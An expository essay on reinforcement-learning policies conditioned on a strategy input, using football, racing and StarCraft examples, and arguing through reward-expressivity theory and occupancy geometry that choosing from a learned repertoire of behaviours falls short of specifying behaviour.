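# Why selecting from a learned strategy repertoire falls short of specifying behaviour

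## Policies that take a strategy as an input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Training usually produces one way of doing a task, but some programs accept an extra input, such as a label, a list of numbers or a sentence, that changes their behaviour. A person can set that input while the program runs, so a simulated football team can defend in one match and attack in the next without being retrained.

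### Learning from reward

An agent is whatever acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state *s*, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward *r*, a single number. In simulated football, the state might list the positions and speeds of the ball and the players, the actions might include a short pass and a sprint, and the reward might be 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the policy as defining the agent's behaviour and the reward signal as defining its goal.

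Reward is also the only feedback. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* points out, the agent finds out what an action earned and which state followed, but not which action would have served it best in the long run. A good pass may earn nothing in itself and still lead to a goal fifty steps later. For this reason training does not try to raise the next reward alone. It tries to raise the expected sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

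E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over chance events, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is this sum calculated from that state onwards.

In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, but they normally stay fixed when the network is in use, so the same input always yields the same probabilities over actions. Getting different behaviour in the same situation then requires either retraining the network or having another input to change.

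### Adding a condition

Researchers write an ordinary policy as π(a|s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. A conditioned policy, π(a|s,z), has one more input, the condition *z*, which a person can set at run time. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a short survey, traces the use of one agent for many goals to work by Kaelbling in 1993, and the neural-network form to the universal value function approximators of 2015, which estimate a value for each pair of state and goal.

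To train such a network, designers need a distribution p(z) from which to draw conditions and a reward r(s,a,z) that depends on the condition drawn. Training then raises the expected discounted reward, averaged over trajectories and draws of *z*.

1. The training program draws a condition *z* from p(z) and holds it fixed for one episode, which is a match or a single attempt at the task.
2. The network plays the episode. At every step it receives both *s* and *z*, and outputs a probability for each action.
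3. The program computes the reward with r(s,a,z). The same pass may earn a good deal under one condition and nothing under another.
4. An update rule changes the weights. Actions that turned out better than the average for that state and that condition become more probable there, and actions that turned out worse become less so.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the same arrangement, where *z* is a goal, such as a place to reach. A common update rule raises or lowers log π(a|s,z) in proportion to the advantage, A(s,z,a) = Q(s,z,a) − V(s,z). Q is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and V is the expected return from *s* before an action is chosen, both given *z*.

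The loop updates the same network under every condition, so skills that all conditions need, such as running towards the ball, only have to be learned once. An update made under one condition can also change behaviour under the others. Mathematically, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a few extra entries in the state. Nothing in the network identifies *z* as an instruction. If setting "passing" to 0.8 makes a team pass more, that is because passing more brought higher reward during training when that entry was near 0.8.

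### Three ways to build a repertoire

A conditioned policy's repertoire is the set of behaviours it learned for the conditions used in training. Designers have built repertoires using rewards that depend on the condition, labelled demonstrations, and unsupervised skill discovery, which rewards the network for behaving differently enough under each condition to be told apart.

Condition-dependent rewards are the most direct route. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, a project at Sony, keep a fixed reward for the task and add a style reward, the part that depends on the condition:

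r(s,a,z) = r_task(s,a) + z₁r₁(s,a) + … + z_N r_N(s,a)

Each rᵢ rewards one style, and zᵢ is its weight. The paper compares the task to a verb and a style to an adverb that modifies it. For example, a robot should clean quietly if a baby is asleep, or quickly if guests are coming. To use invented numbers, suppose a quick clean earns 15 points of task reward and makes 8 units of noise, while a slow clean earns 8 points and makes 2 units, and the style reward is minus the noise. At z = 0, the quick clean scores higher, 15 to 8. At z = 2, the quick clean scores 15 − 16 = −1 and the slow clean scores 8 − 4 = 4, so the slow clean is better. The best behaviour switches at z = 7/6. A network trained across this range of weights can learn both ways of cleaning and when to use each.

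Capobianco and colleagues applied the method to the racing game Gran Turismo 7, to combat in the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, and to a simulated walking humanoid. In the racing game, the styles cover overtaking, defending, aggressiveness, and saving tyres and fuel. A car that spares its tyres laps more slowly, and the user decides how much pace to give up. For the combat game, they also reused experience. The training program took each recorded step, recomputed its reward under four newly drawn style vectors, and updated the network on all five versions. From a fight with a bow, the network could therefore also learn something about the reward it would have received if the request had been for traps.

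Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations, training a network to predict a demonstrator's action from the state. When the demonstrators differ, the network tends to learn an average that may resemble none of them. Justesen, González Duque and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations*, addressed this with 7,777 replays of people playing the strategy game StarCraft II. They described each replay by the player's mix of army units, compressed that description to two numbers, and labelled every state and action in the replay with them. The network learned to predict the action from the state and the two numbers. At run time, a person or an automatic search between games could change the numbers to get a different build order, the sequence in which a player produces buildings and units. With such a search, the policy did better than ordinary imitation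 against one of the game's built-in opponents. The network handled only the build order, while scripted procedures moved the units.

Unsupervised skill discovery needs neither a task reward nor demonstrations. In the method of Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, the condition is an arbitrary skill number, drawn at random for each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states that the agent visits, and the agent earns

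r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill number. With 50 equally likely skills, a discriminator reduced to guessing gives q = 1/50 and the reward is zero. If it gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 45, or about 3.8. The method also rewards acting as randomly as possible, which pushes the skills further apart. A simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, but Eysenbach and colleagues report that none of its skills walked in a straight line. Nobody had asked for one. A skill number in this method means whatever training happened to attach to it, and a person has to watch the agent to find out what that is.

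### A football team that takes instructions

The fullest example of a strategy given as an input is Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies, a football-playing system developed largely at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) present it in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*. They trained its two parts separately. One is a policy that plays football conditioned on a vector of style parameters. The other, the Style Interpreter, turns a sentence such as "prioritise defence and counterattack quickly" into values for those parameters.

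The policy plays five-a-side matches in Google Research Football, an open-source simulator with offside, corner kicks and red cards. A match lasts 3,000 steps. According to an appendix to *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, the policy controls four outfield players on each side and the game's built-in program controls the goalkeeper. Each player has 19 actions, including eight directions of movement, three kinds of pass, a shot and a sliding tackle. Ten behaviours each have a style parameter that scales or switches a reward.

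| Style parameter | Possible values | What the attached reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 to 1 | Winning the match |
| Goal | 0 to 1 | Scoring |
| Lose Goal | 0 to 1 | Not conceding; a higher value means a heavier penalty for each goal let in |
| Hold Ball | 0 to 1 | Keeping hold of the ball |
| Get Possession | 0 to 1 | Having possession |
| Formation | 0 to 1 | Taking up a target formation, from deep to far forward |
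| Spacing | 0 to 1 | Keeping a target distance between players, from close to wide |
| Pass | 0 to 1 | Making effective passes |
| Shot | on or off, by type | Shooting from the goal area or from the penalty area |
| Move | on or off, by type | Running, dribbling or sprinting |

Every player on the team receives these rewards, no matter who earned them. For example, when one player scores, all of them receive the Goal reward. Sharing rewards is meant to encourage teamwork.

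Training followed the loop already described. Before each match the program drew a set of style parameters, favouring settings under which the policy's actions were less random. The network trained first against the simulator's built-in opponent and then by self-play, where the opponent improves along with the learner and also varies in style. The network processes the style parameters and the match state in separate layers, joins the results, and produces a probability for each of the 19 actions. In tests that changed one parameter at a time, the corresponding statistic mostly changed with it.

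The Style Interpreter is built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model whose weights Sun and colleagues kept frozen. The model converts the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a further layer turns that list into a provisional score Yᵢ for each style parameter. The model also reads a fixed description of the behaviour that each parameter controls, and a small added network uses the result to compute a scale γᵢ (not the discount factor) and a shift βᵢ. The parameter's final setting is γᵢYᵢ + βᵢ.

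Training the interpreter required sentences paired with correct settings, and other language models produced most of the sentences and settings. GPT-4 wrote about 8,600 instructions for six tactics, which people then checked. DeepSeek-R1 proposed parameter values for each instruction. GPT-4 reviewed the values, and human experts checked a random tenth of the pairs and every case that GPT-4 had sent back. On sentences held out from training, the interpreter had a mean absolute error of 0.671, against 0.751 for the best of three earlier methods, and took about a tenth of a second per sentence. These errors are useful for little beyond ranking the methods. They cannot be averages per parameter on the 0-to-1 scale, because always answering 0.5 would never miss by more than 0.5.

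The six tactics were Positive Attack, All-out Attack, Balanced Play, Counter Attack, Park the Bus (football slang for packing the defence) and Tiki-Taka (a game of short passes and long possession). In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested 30 instructions for each tactic, ten times each, against opponents with randomly drawn styles, for a total of 1,800 tests. They compared match statistics instead of scoring whether the team had carried out each instruction, because they considered it "impractical" to judge this by predefined rules in such a complex game.

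The statistics differ between tactics as a football follower would expect. Both attacking tactics produced more goals and shots than Balanced Play, but All-out Attack had a lower win rate because the team conceded more goals and drew fewer matches. The team sat deeper under Counter Attack, with a wider gap between defenders and forwards, and drew more often. Park the Bus brought the players close together and led to a very high share of draws. Tiki-Taka also brought the players close together, and had the highest possession and the most passes.

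These results are good evidence that the policy responds to the strategy it is given. Sun and colleagues also replaced their interpreter with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B, and the pattern stayed broadly the same, which suggests that the variety of play comes from the trained policy and depends little on which program translates the sentence. Their own interpreter matched the requested styles more closely than the others but won fewer matches than most of them. The results are weaker evidence about quality of play, because possession, passes, spacing and goals are close to the quantities that the style rewards encourage. A high pass count under Tiki-Taka confirms that the Pass and Get Possession settings had their intended effect, but a coach would also want to know things such as whether the passes opened up the defence.

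### Why people want such an interface

Team play is hard to specify by the usual means, such as a reward. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons the full eleven-a-side game is difficult for reinforcement learning. Rewards are rare, matches are long, and the results of actions depend heavily on chance. When a team scores, it is unclear which player's contribution deserves the credit. The number of joint policies also grows exponentially with the number of players. Even in the five-a-side game, four players with 19 actions each have 130,321 possible joint actions at every step. Designers can make rewards more frequent by rewarding intermediate events, but each such reward has to stand in for a judgement that the designer cannot easily state. For example, a team that earns a point per pass has a reason to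 pass even when passing doesn't help.

Demonstrating a strategy is also difficult, because a person with a game controller steers one footballer at a time and so cannot show a program how a whole team should counterattack. Footage of professional matches is plentiful, but it shows movements, not the commands that would reproduce them in a simulator. *TacSIm* (Wen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents a dataset and benchmark, built from Premier League broadcasts, for imitating all eleven players of a team. According to the paper, football imitation research had mostly pursued goals and win rates and had paid less attention to reproducing the tactics of real teams.

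Conditioning can avoid both problems. The designers write ten fairly simple rewards, the network learns which actions earn reward under every mixture of them, and the user asks for a mixture in ordinary words, so nobody has to define a counterattack. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the policy learns to respond to parameters and training doesn't require judging whether an instruction succeeded. But this also means there was no check during training that a counterattack was what the user had in mind, or that it was a good one.

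An operator can change what a trained system does by setting its strategy input, but training has shaped the behaviours that the input brings out. How much control does this give the operator over tactics outside the repertoire, and over how the system carries out the chosen strategy?

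## The difference between selecting a behaviour and specifying one

An operator who sets a strategy input may be selecting one of several behaviours the trained network already has, or specifying what counts as acceptable and getting a system that conforms. How much control the operator has depends on which of these is happening. Someone who types "sit deep" can't easily tell, because the team could drop back towards its own goal in either case.

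In an invented football team, one conditioned policy controls all the players. Training gave it three labels, *press* (chase the ball high up the pitch), *sit deep* (defend close to goal) and *keep the ball*. The manager also wants two behaviours that have no label. "Swap wings every five minutes" would have the team alternate between attacking down the left and down the right. "Sit deep, but never foul" adds a restriction on how the players carry out an existing label.

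### What the two words mean

The reachable set of a conditioned policy contains every behaviour that some allowed condition brings out of the fixed network. If Z is the collection of allowed conditions, the set is

R = { π(·|·,z) : z in Z }

Each member of R is a complete policy. R can be larger than the repertoire because it includes behaviours under conditions absent from training, such as a slider position between two practised ones. Selecting means setting *z* to get one member of R. The invented team accepts only three labels, so its R has at most three members.

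An operator can get more behaviours from the same network by changing *z* during play. Capobianco and colleagues tested their combat agent by switching the requested style in the middle of fights, which they had never done in training. The agent changed weapons an average of 3.5 steps after a request, less than a second, and still won nearly all its fights. The manager could therefore use a stopwatch to swap wings every five minutes if the team had labels for attacking left and attacking right. The invented team has no such labels, and switching between *press* and *keep the ball* doesn't let the manager choose the wing.

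Specifying is an idea from software engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of an app that blocks nuisance calls. Its specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update the list regularly and check every incoming call against it. If a listed number gets through, the app is at fault and the programmers have to fix it. A model, by contrast, describes a system, and when the two disagree, the model has to change. The philosopher Raymond Turner writes that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". He treats this as an idealisation, since people also revise specifications that prove impossible to meet or that fail to capture what users wanted.

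Specifying behaviour means stating what is acceptable and having something that makes the system's behaviour satisfy that statement. The statement defines a set A of acceptable behaviours. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on producing formal specifications for computer programs, defines a specification as sound when everything the program can do falls inside A. Setting *z* gives the manager one policy from R, but does not ensure that the policy lies in A.

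A specification can also leave many details open. "Never foul" is a perfectly good specification, although it doesn't determine formation or passing. The problem with a label is therefore that its user doesn't choose which details to fix, rather than that it leaves some open. The writer of a specification makes that choice, whereas the user of a label gets whatever the designers and the training process produced.

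### The argument and its premises

With these definitions, the argument has four premises:

1. At run time the network is fixed, so a condition can only reach behaviours in the reachable set.
2. Training shaped that set.
3. The set omits behaviours that operators may want.
4. A condition fixes only what training tied to it.

Therefore, setting a condition does not specify behaviour.

Premise 1 is true by definition once the weights stop changing, so it shows less than it seems to. An ordinary computer is also a fixed machine with an input. Loading a program selects one of the behaviours the hardware allows, but the program still specifies what the machine should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to the philosopher Duncan, who holds that a machine that departs from its program is malfunctioning. Programs can specify behaviour because there are a vast number of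 them and because engineers built the machine so that each instruction has a known effect. If conditions differ from programs in these respects, the other premises have to show it.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, but hardly a controversial one. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and the label *sit deep* has no more to do with defending than *press* has. The design of the network and the rules of the game also shape the resulting behaviour. Training can shape a behaviour that the agent has not practised. Capobianco and colleagues' agent could often combine two requested styles that training had practically never paired, so a reachable set can extend beyond the repertoire.

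Premise 3 is also empirical, and it depends on what a given operator wants as well as on the network. For the invented team, "swap wings every five minutes" probably lies outside the set, because no label had anything to do with wings. Also, if the state contains no clock and the network has no memory, a policy under a constant label cannot keep to a five-minute schedule, however long it trains.

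Premise 4 is easy to misread because, with the weights frozen, the label does determine the probability of every action in every state, including every tackle. But the manager who chooses *sit deep* has several things in mind, and training may have rewarded only one of them. Suppose it rewarded the team for keeping its defenders near the goal and did not penalise fouls. The number of fouls under *sit deep* is then whatever went along with high returns in training, and the manager has no input for adding "but never foul". Similarly, Capobianco and colleagues' agent learned to blast parts off its opponents with explosives because the reward did not distinguish a detached part from a destroyed one.

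Premise 4 is also slightly too strong. Some of what the manager wants may come from the task reward, which applies under every label. If the designers had penalised fouls throughout training and the penalty had worked, *sit deep* would produce clean defending even if the manager didn't ask for it. The premise should be that a condition secures only what training tied to that condition or to all conditions. Experiments are needed to determine how much behaviour this leaves unspecified in real systems.

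Either of two arguments is enough to reach the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 concern coverage. Choosing a setting of *z* cannot specify a behaviour that no setting produces. Premise 4 concerns execution, and it would still apply if the team had a hundred labels.

### How much a choice among labels can convey

A small calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. Imagine a world with 10 states and 4 actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, so the number of such policies is

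4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 = 2²⁰

Singling out one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) policies takes 20 bits, or twenty answers to yes-or-no questions. A choice among 8 labels provides 3 bits, since 8 = 2³, and can select at most 8 of the policies, or one in 131,072. The operator therefore supplies 3 of the 20 bits, and training supplied the other 17 by determining which eight policies the labels select.

The count exaggerates the loss in some respects. Policies that differ only in a state the agent never enters are indistinguishable in play, and most of the million would be useless. The calculation shows that eight labels miss nearly all policies, but not whether anybody wants one of the policies they miss.

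An operator who can choose the label separately in each of the 10 states has 8¹⁰ possible combinations, or 30 bits. If the labels together produce all four actions in every state, the operator can get any of the 1,048,576 policies. But the operator is then choosing every action, so the trained network no longer contributes anything.

The limit can also apply to a continuous condition. A slider from 0 to 1 has infinitely many positions, but it may carry no more usable information than a few labels. The amount depends on how many behaviours an operator can tell apart, and many positions may produce the same behaviour. For the cleaning robot in the previous section, every weight led to either the quick clean or the slow one, so the slider conveyed one bit.

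*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a related limit on unsupervised skill discovery. It covers methods that maximise the mutual information between the condition and the states visited, which measures how much someone can learn about the condition by observing the states. These methods can learn only a finite number of distinct skills. Any further skills are duplicates, even though some policies that would be optimal for some reward have not been learned. In one example with three states, the method learns three distinct skills, and in another it learns only two. The proof assumes a finite number of states and ignores the errors of real neural networks, so it describes the skills that would result from optimising the training objective perfectly.

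Other sliders convey more information. The simulated humanoid that Capobianco and colleagues trained can walk with any step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres in any of three arm poses. With step lengths rounded to the nearest centimetre, there are 36 × 3 = 108 combinations, or nearly 7 bits. But those bits specify only step length and arm pose, because the designers made only those features adjustable.

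### When a short choice is enough

A short menu is enough when it holds what the operator wants. In Capobianco and colleagues' racing experiments, the settings for saving tyres or fuel could extend the time before a pit stop by as much as 60 percent, though laps were 2 to 3 seconds slower when the car saved as much as possible. A race engineer who wants to make that trade doesn't need millions of other ways to drive. The number of bits an operator needs depends on how varied their wants are. Three labels are enough if the football manager only ever wants to press, sit deep or keep the ball.

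This reply is correct, so the argument cannot show that selection always gives poor control. Premise 3 is false for the race engineer because someone at Sony knew that racing teams care about tyres and fuel, wrote a penalty for using them up, and trained the car under many strengths of that penalty. The slider is shorthand for this earlier design and training.

The reply holds where designers have foreseen what the operator will want, and it gets weaker as wants become harder to foresee. Suppose the opposing left-back starts limping in the sixtieth minute and the manager wants to attack that side. No designer could have written a label for that exact situation, although one might have included a control for the side of attack. The operator also has to know whether a label produces the behaviour they want. *Sit deep* might stand for clean defending or for frequent fouling, and the manager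 can't tell which from the label. Watching matches lets the manager check their understanding of the system, but if the team fouls, they can only correct their idea of what *sit deep* means.

### Reward functions are incomplete specifications too

A more troublesome objection to the comparison is that the reward functions designers use to train the network, like conditions, may be unable to express everything an operator might want. Theorists have studied this question in detail and confirmed this limit.

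Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies from better to worse, or as an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that result from acting. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest possible return and every other policy earns less. They proved that for each kind of task, there are pairs of task and environment for which no Markov reward works. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable if the agent keeps to it.

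A football version shows why. Suppose the manager wants the team to pick one wing and stay with it, and doesn't care which. The team starts attacks from two situations, winning the ball in midfield and winning it in defence, and in each it can go left or right. Write LR for going left from midfield and right from defence, and so on. LL and RR are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. To keep the sums simple, assume that the choice of wing does not affect how often either situation arises. Each policy's value is then one number for its choice from midfield plus another for its choice from defence, and so

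V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If LL and RR were each better than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right. No assignment of rewards can bring that about. The reward sees one attack at a time, and the wish concerns how attacks relate to each other.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists, and constructs it if so, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A designer with a small enough problem can therefore find out before training if no Markov reward will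 work. The analysis assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies, and a football simulator is far too large for such a check.

This does fairly little harm in the wing example. The designer can reward going left and get LL, a team that stays on one wing. The designer loses only the chance to discover through training which wing is better. Other inexpressible tasks are harmless for a different reason. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

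Any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. One such reward gives 1 point for the action the policy takes in each state and nothing for the others. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, a designer can therefore pick out any of the 1,048,576 policies by choosing a reward, whereas an operator with eight labels can pick out at most 8. But the designer has to know the right action in every state, and people use reinforcement learning because they don't know those actions in advance.

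Skalse and Abate therefore set a harder test: whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank the second-best above the tenth-best. "Sit deep, but never foul" fails this test. Read strictly, it means that fewer fouls always come first and that defensive depth decides between teams that foul equally often. A team that never fouls but defends very badly should then rank above any team that fouls. A fixed penalty of 100 points per foul doesn't guarantee this. A team that fouls once in 200 matches loses only half a point per match on average, so a little extra depth can put it ahead of a team that never fouls. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the same problem occurs with teams that foul even less often.

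Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several separate rewards only if the ranking is based on a fixed weighted sum of them. A strict order of priority does not meet this condition, except in degenerate cases, and a limit such as "sit as deep as possible with at most two fouls a match" does not meet it either. A goal with such a limit may also require some randomness, whereas maximising a single reward always has a deterministic best policy. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that should forage half the time.

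In a small finite world, a large enough fixed penalty would make the best policy one that avoids the penalised behaviour, as long as such a policy exists. The theorem is about how the policies below the best one are ranked. It is a reason not to rely on fixed penalties to guide training, but it doesn't rule out that a designer could get a well-behaved team with one.

Richer languages remove some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the team that must stay on one wing, two rewards are enough if both situations arise equally often. One gives +1 for a left attack from midfield and −1 for a left attack from defence, the other gives the opposite, and both totals must be at least zero. LL and RR meet this requirement with totals of zero on both rewards,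 while LR and RL each fall below zero on one.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. Two of these are linear temporal logic, which builds statements from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and reward machines, which add a small memory so that the reward can depend on what happened earlier. Each can express some objectives that the other can't, and some that Markov rewards can't. But a match either satisfies a temporal logic formula or doesn't, so where chance plays no part, temporal logic cannot rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best.

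Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressiveness and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They did not measure how hard the expressive ones are to optimise, but one of their constructions suggests that they could be difficult. It can express any numerical scoring of policies by how often they make each transition, but it needs one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 for the world with 10 states and 4 actions.

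### The contrast that survives

These results show that no practical formalism expresses every task, so the ability to express any task can't be what separates rewards, which specify behaviour, from conditions, which select it. The remaining difference is partly one of degree. In the ten-state world, rewards can single out any deterministic policy, while eight labels can single out only eight.

Subramani and colleagues define an objective specification as something that ranks all the policies possible in an environment, including ones that nobody has trained and ones that nobody would want. With such a ranking, a designer can judge whether any team did better or worse than another. The label *sit deep* selects one policy but doesn't rank any. Researchers can add a measure of adherence, such as the defenders' average distance from the goal, but then the measure serves as the specification,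 and it covers only what they decided to measure.

Rankings matter when an operator combines wishes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences over policies to their meaning. They point out that combining two goals is different from combining the behaviours that serve them. In their example, a rat may want a big cheese and a small one to its left, or the big cheese and a small one to its right. Averaging the best routes for these two goals gives a path up the middle that misses both small cheeses, whereas a rat that wanted all three would take a different route. Similarly, an operator who specifies "sit deep and never foul" combines the goals and leaves an optimiser to find behaviour that serves both. If the operator instead blends a *sit deep* setting with a *play carefully* setting, the network's output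 for that blend may be what they wanted, but only if training made it so.

Selecting a behaviour and specifying one differ most in what happens when the behaviour doesn't match what was stated. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "specification" for the parameters that determine how several components, such as progress and smoothness, combine into one reward. The word fits during training, because a poor score on that reward leads to a change in the weights. At run time, the same parameters are only inputs to a frozen network. Unless someone has added a separate check, the system doesn't compute the score, and nothing changes if the behaviour would have scored badly.

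Writing a reward doesn't guarantee the result either. The trained team may still foul because training stopped short of the best policy or because the reward left out something the designer cares about. But a designer who sees the fouls can change the reward, train again and test the outcome, whereas the manager can only choose another label.

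## Which behaviours a learned repertoire contains

Choosing another label helps only if some label produces the behaviour the operator wants. Premise 3 claims that a reachable set leaves out behaviours that operators may want. Nobody can list every behaviour possible in a football simulator and compare the list with the labels. But in a world with a handful of states, a few lines of arithmetic cover every policy, including those a training method fails to learn.

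### Behaviour as a share of time

An occupancy distribution describes a policy by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later steps discounted. For a state *s* the share is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in *s* at step *t*. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Take an invented world with three places in a row and γ = 0.9. The agent starts in the middle. It can go left or right, and either move is permanent. It can also try to stay in the middle, but one time in nine it slips to one side or the other, with equal probability, and cannot get back. This world has three deterministic policies:

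| Policy | Share of time on the left | In the middle | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An agent that goes left is in the middle only at the first step, which has weight 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An agent that tries to stay is still in the middle at step *t* with probability (8/9)ᵗ. With the discount, each step contributes 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 times as much as the previous one, so the discounted share of time it spends in the middle is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

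Because the three shares add up to 1, each policy is a point in a flat triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in one place. The three policies form the corners of a smaller triangle inside it, and the agent can reach any point in that triangle by mixing them. Eysenbach and colleagues describe two ways to mix in their 2021 paper on the geometry of skill learning. The agent can toss a coin before each episode and follow one policy throughout, or it can follow a single policy that randomises at every step. To land halfway between *go left* and *stay* with the second method, the agent should go left with probability 1/6 whenever it is in the middle, rather than 1/2, because an agent that stays spends five times as long in the middle as one that goes left.

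In any finite world, the achievable occupancy distributions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a finite number of corners. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, although some deterministic policies lie elsewhere in the shape. Two policies that spend the same time in each state share a point, even if they take different actions or visit the states in a different order, so a point doesn't fully describe what a policy does.

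### Why some corner is always best

If the reward depends only on the state, the expected discounted return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

ρ(s₁)r(s₁) + ρ(s₂)r(s₂) + …

with one term for each state (the subscripts here number the states, not the steps). This is a weighted average of the rewards, so a mixture of two policies earns something between what the two policies earn. It can't beat the better of them. Every point of the polytope is a mixture of corners, and therefore some corner does at least as well as any other policy.

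If the reward in the three-place world is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, *stay* earns 0.5, while *go left* and *go right* earn 0.1 each. If the reward is instead 1 on either side and 0 in the middle, *go left*, *go right* and every mixture of the two earn 0.9. For any reward, at least one best policy is at a corner, though others may not be, as these mixtures show. Every corner is also a best policy for some reward.

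This makes the corners a natural standard of coverage. If an operator's wishes can be expressed as a reward on states, a repertoire that contains every corner will always include a best policy. The same holds for rewards on actions if the designer adds the latest action to the state, though this enlarges the state space. There can be as many corners as deterministic policies, or |A|^|S| for |A| actions and |S| states.

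### At most one skill per state

A conditioning input that could encode any reward would let an operator specify behaviour if training were perfect. With unsupervised skill discovery, the operator can choose only from the skills that training found. Theorists have worked out which skills these are for methods that maximise mutual information.

The mutual information between skills and states can be written as an average distance:

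I(S;Z) = average over skills of D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)

Here ρ_z is the occupancy distribution of skill *z*, and ρ̄ is the average over all skills, weighted by how often training draws each one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals the sum over states of ρ_z(s) log₂[ρ_z(s)/ρ̄(s)], in bits. An idealised learner chooses which policies to use as skills and how often to draw each. The objective is an average of these divergences, so the learner can increase it by dropping any policy that is closer to ρ̄ than the others.

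In the three-place world, suppose the learner draws *go left* and *go right* equally often. Then ρ̄ is (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), and each of the two skills is 0.9 bits away from it. *Stay* is only 0.74 bits away, so including it would lower the average distance, and the method never learns it. An operator who wants the agent in the middle gets it there only 10 percent of the time with either label, although 50 percent is possible. Giving the learner a hundred labels would not help, because the other 98 would be copies of these two skills.

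Eysenbach and colleagues proved the general result that skills learned in this way always lie at corners of the polytope, because moving probability from a point inside it to the corners around that point raises the mutual information. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some reward. The learned skills are also all the same distance from ρ̄, as *go left* and *go right* are.

Counting equations and unknowns then limits the number of skills. The average ρ̄ consists of |S| shares that add up to 1, so it has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds one equation, which sets its distance from ρ̄ equal to the common distance. Once there are |S| skills, the equations fix all the unknowns, and a further skill could satisfy its own equation only by coincidence. With three states, this is like drawing a circle, since three points determine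 it and a fourth will not usually lie on it. The theorem assumes that no such coincidences occur, in which case the method learns at most |S| distinct skills. In highly symmetric worlds this assumption can fail, and the method may then learn more.

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the method can learn at most 10 skills. Such a world has at most 1,048,576 corners and may have far fewer. The three-place world has only three corners, and the method still misses one of them.

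Eysenbach and colleagues also checked two obvious repairs. The first counts actions as well as states in the mutual information, which raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, or 40 in the larger world. In their three-state example, however, the method still found only three of the six corners, even with the extra skills. The second trains one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward for that pair alone. In a world with three states and two actions, none of the resulting policies was best for a reward given for being in either of two states. In 2021 they knew of no practical algorithm that finds every corner.

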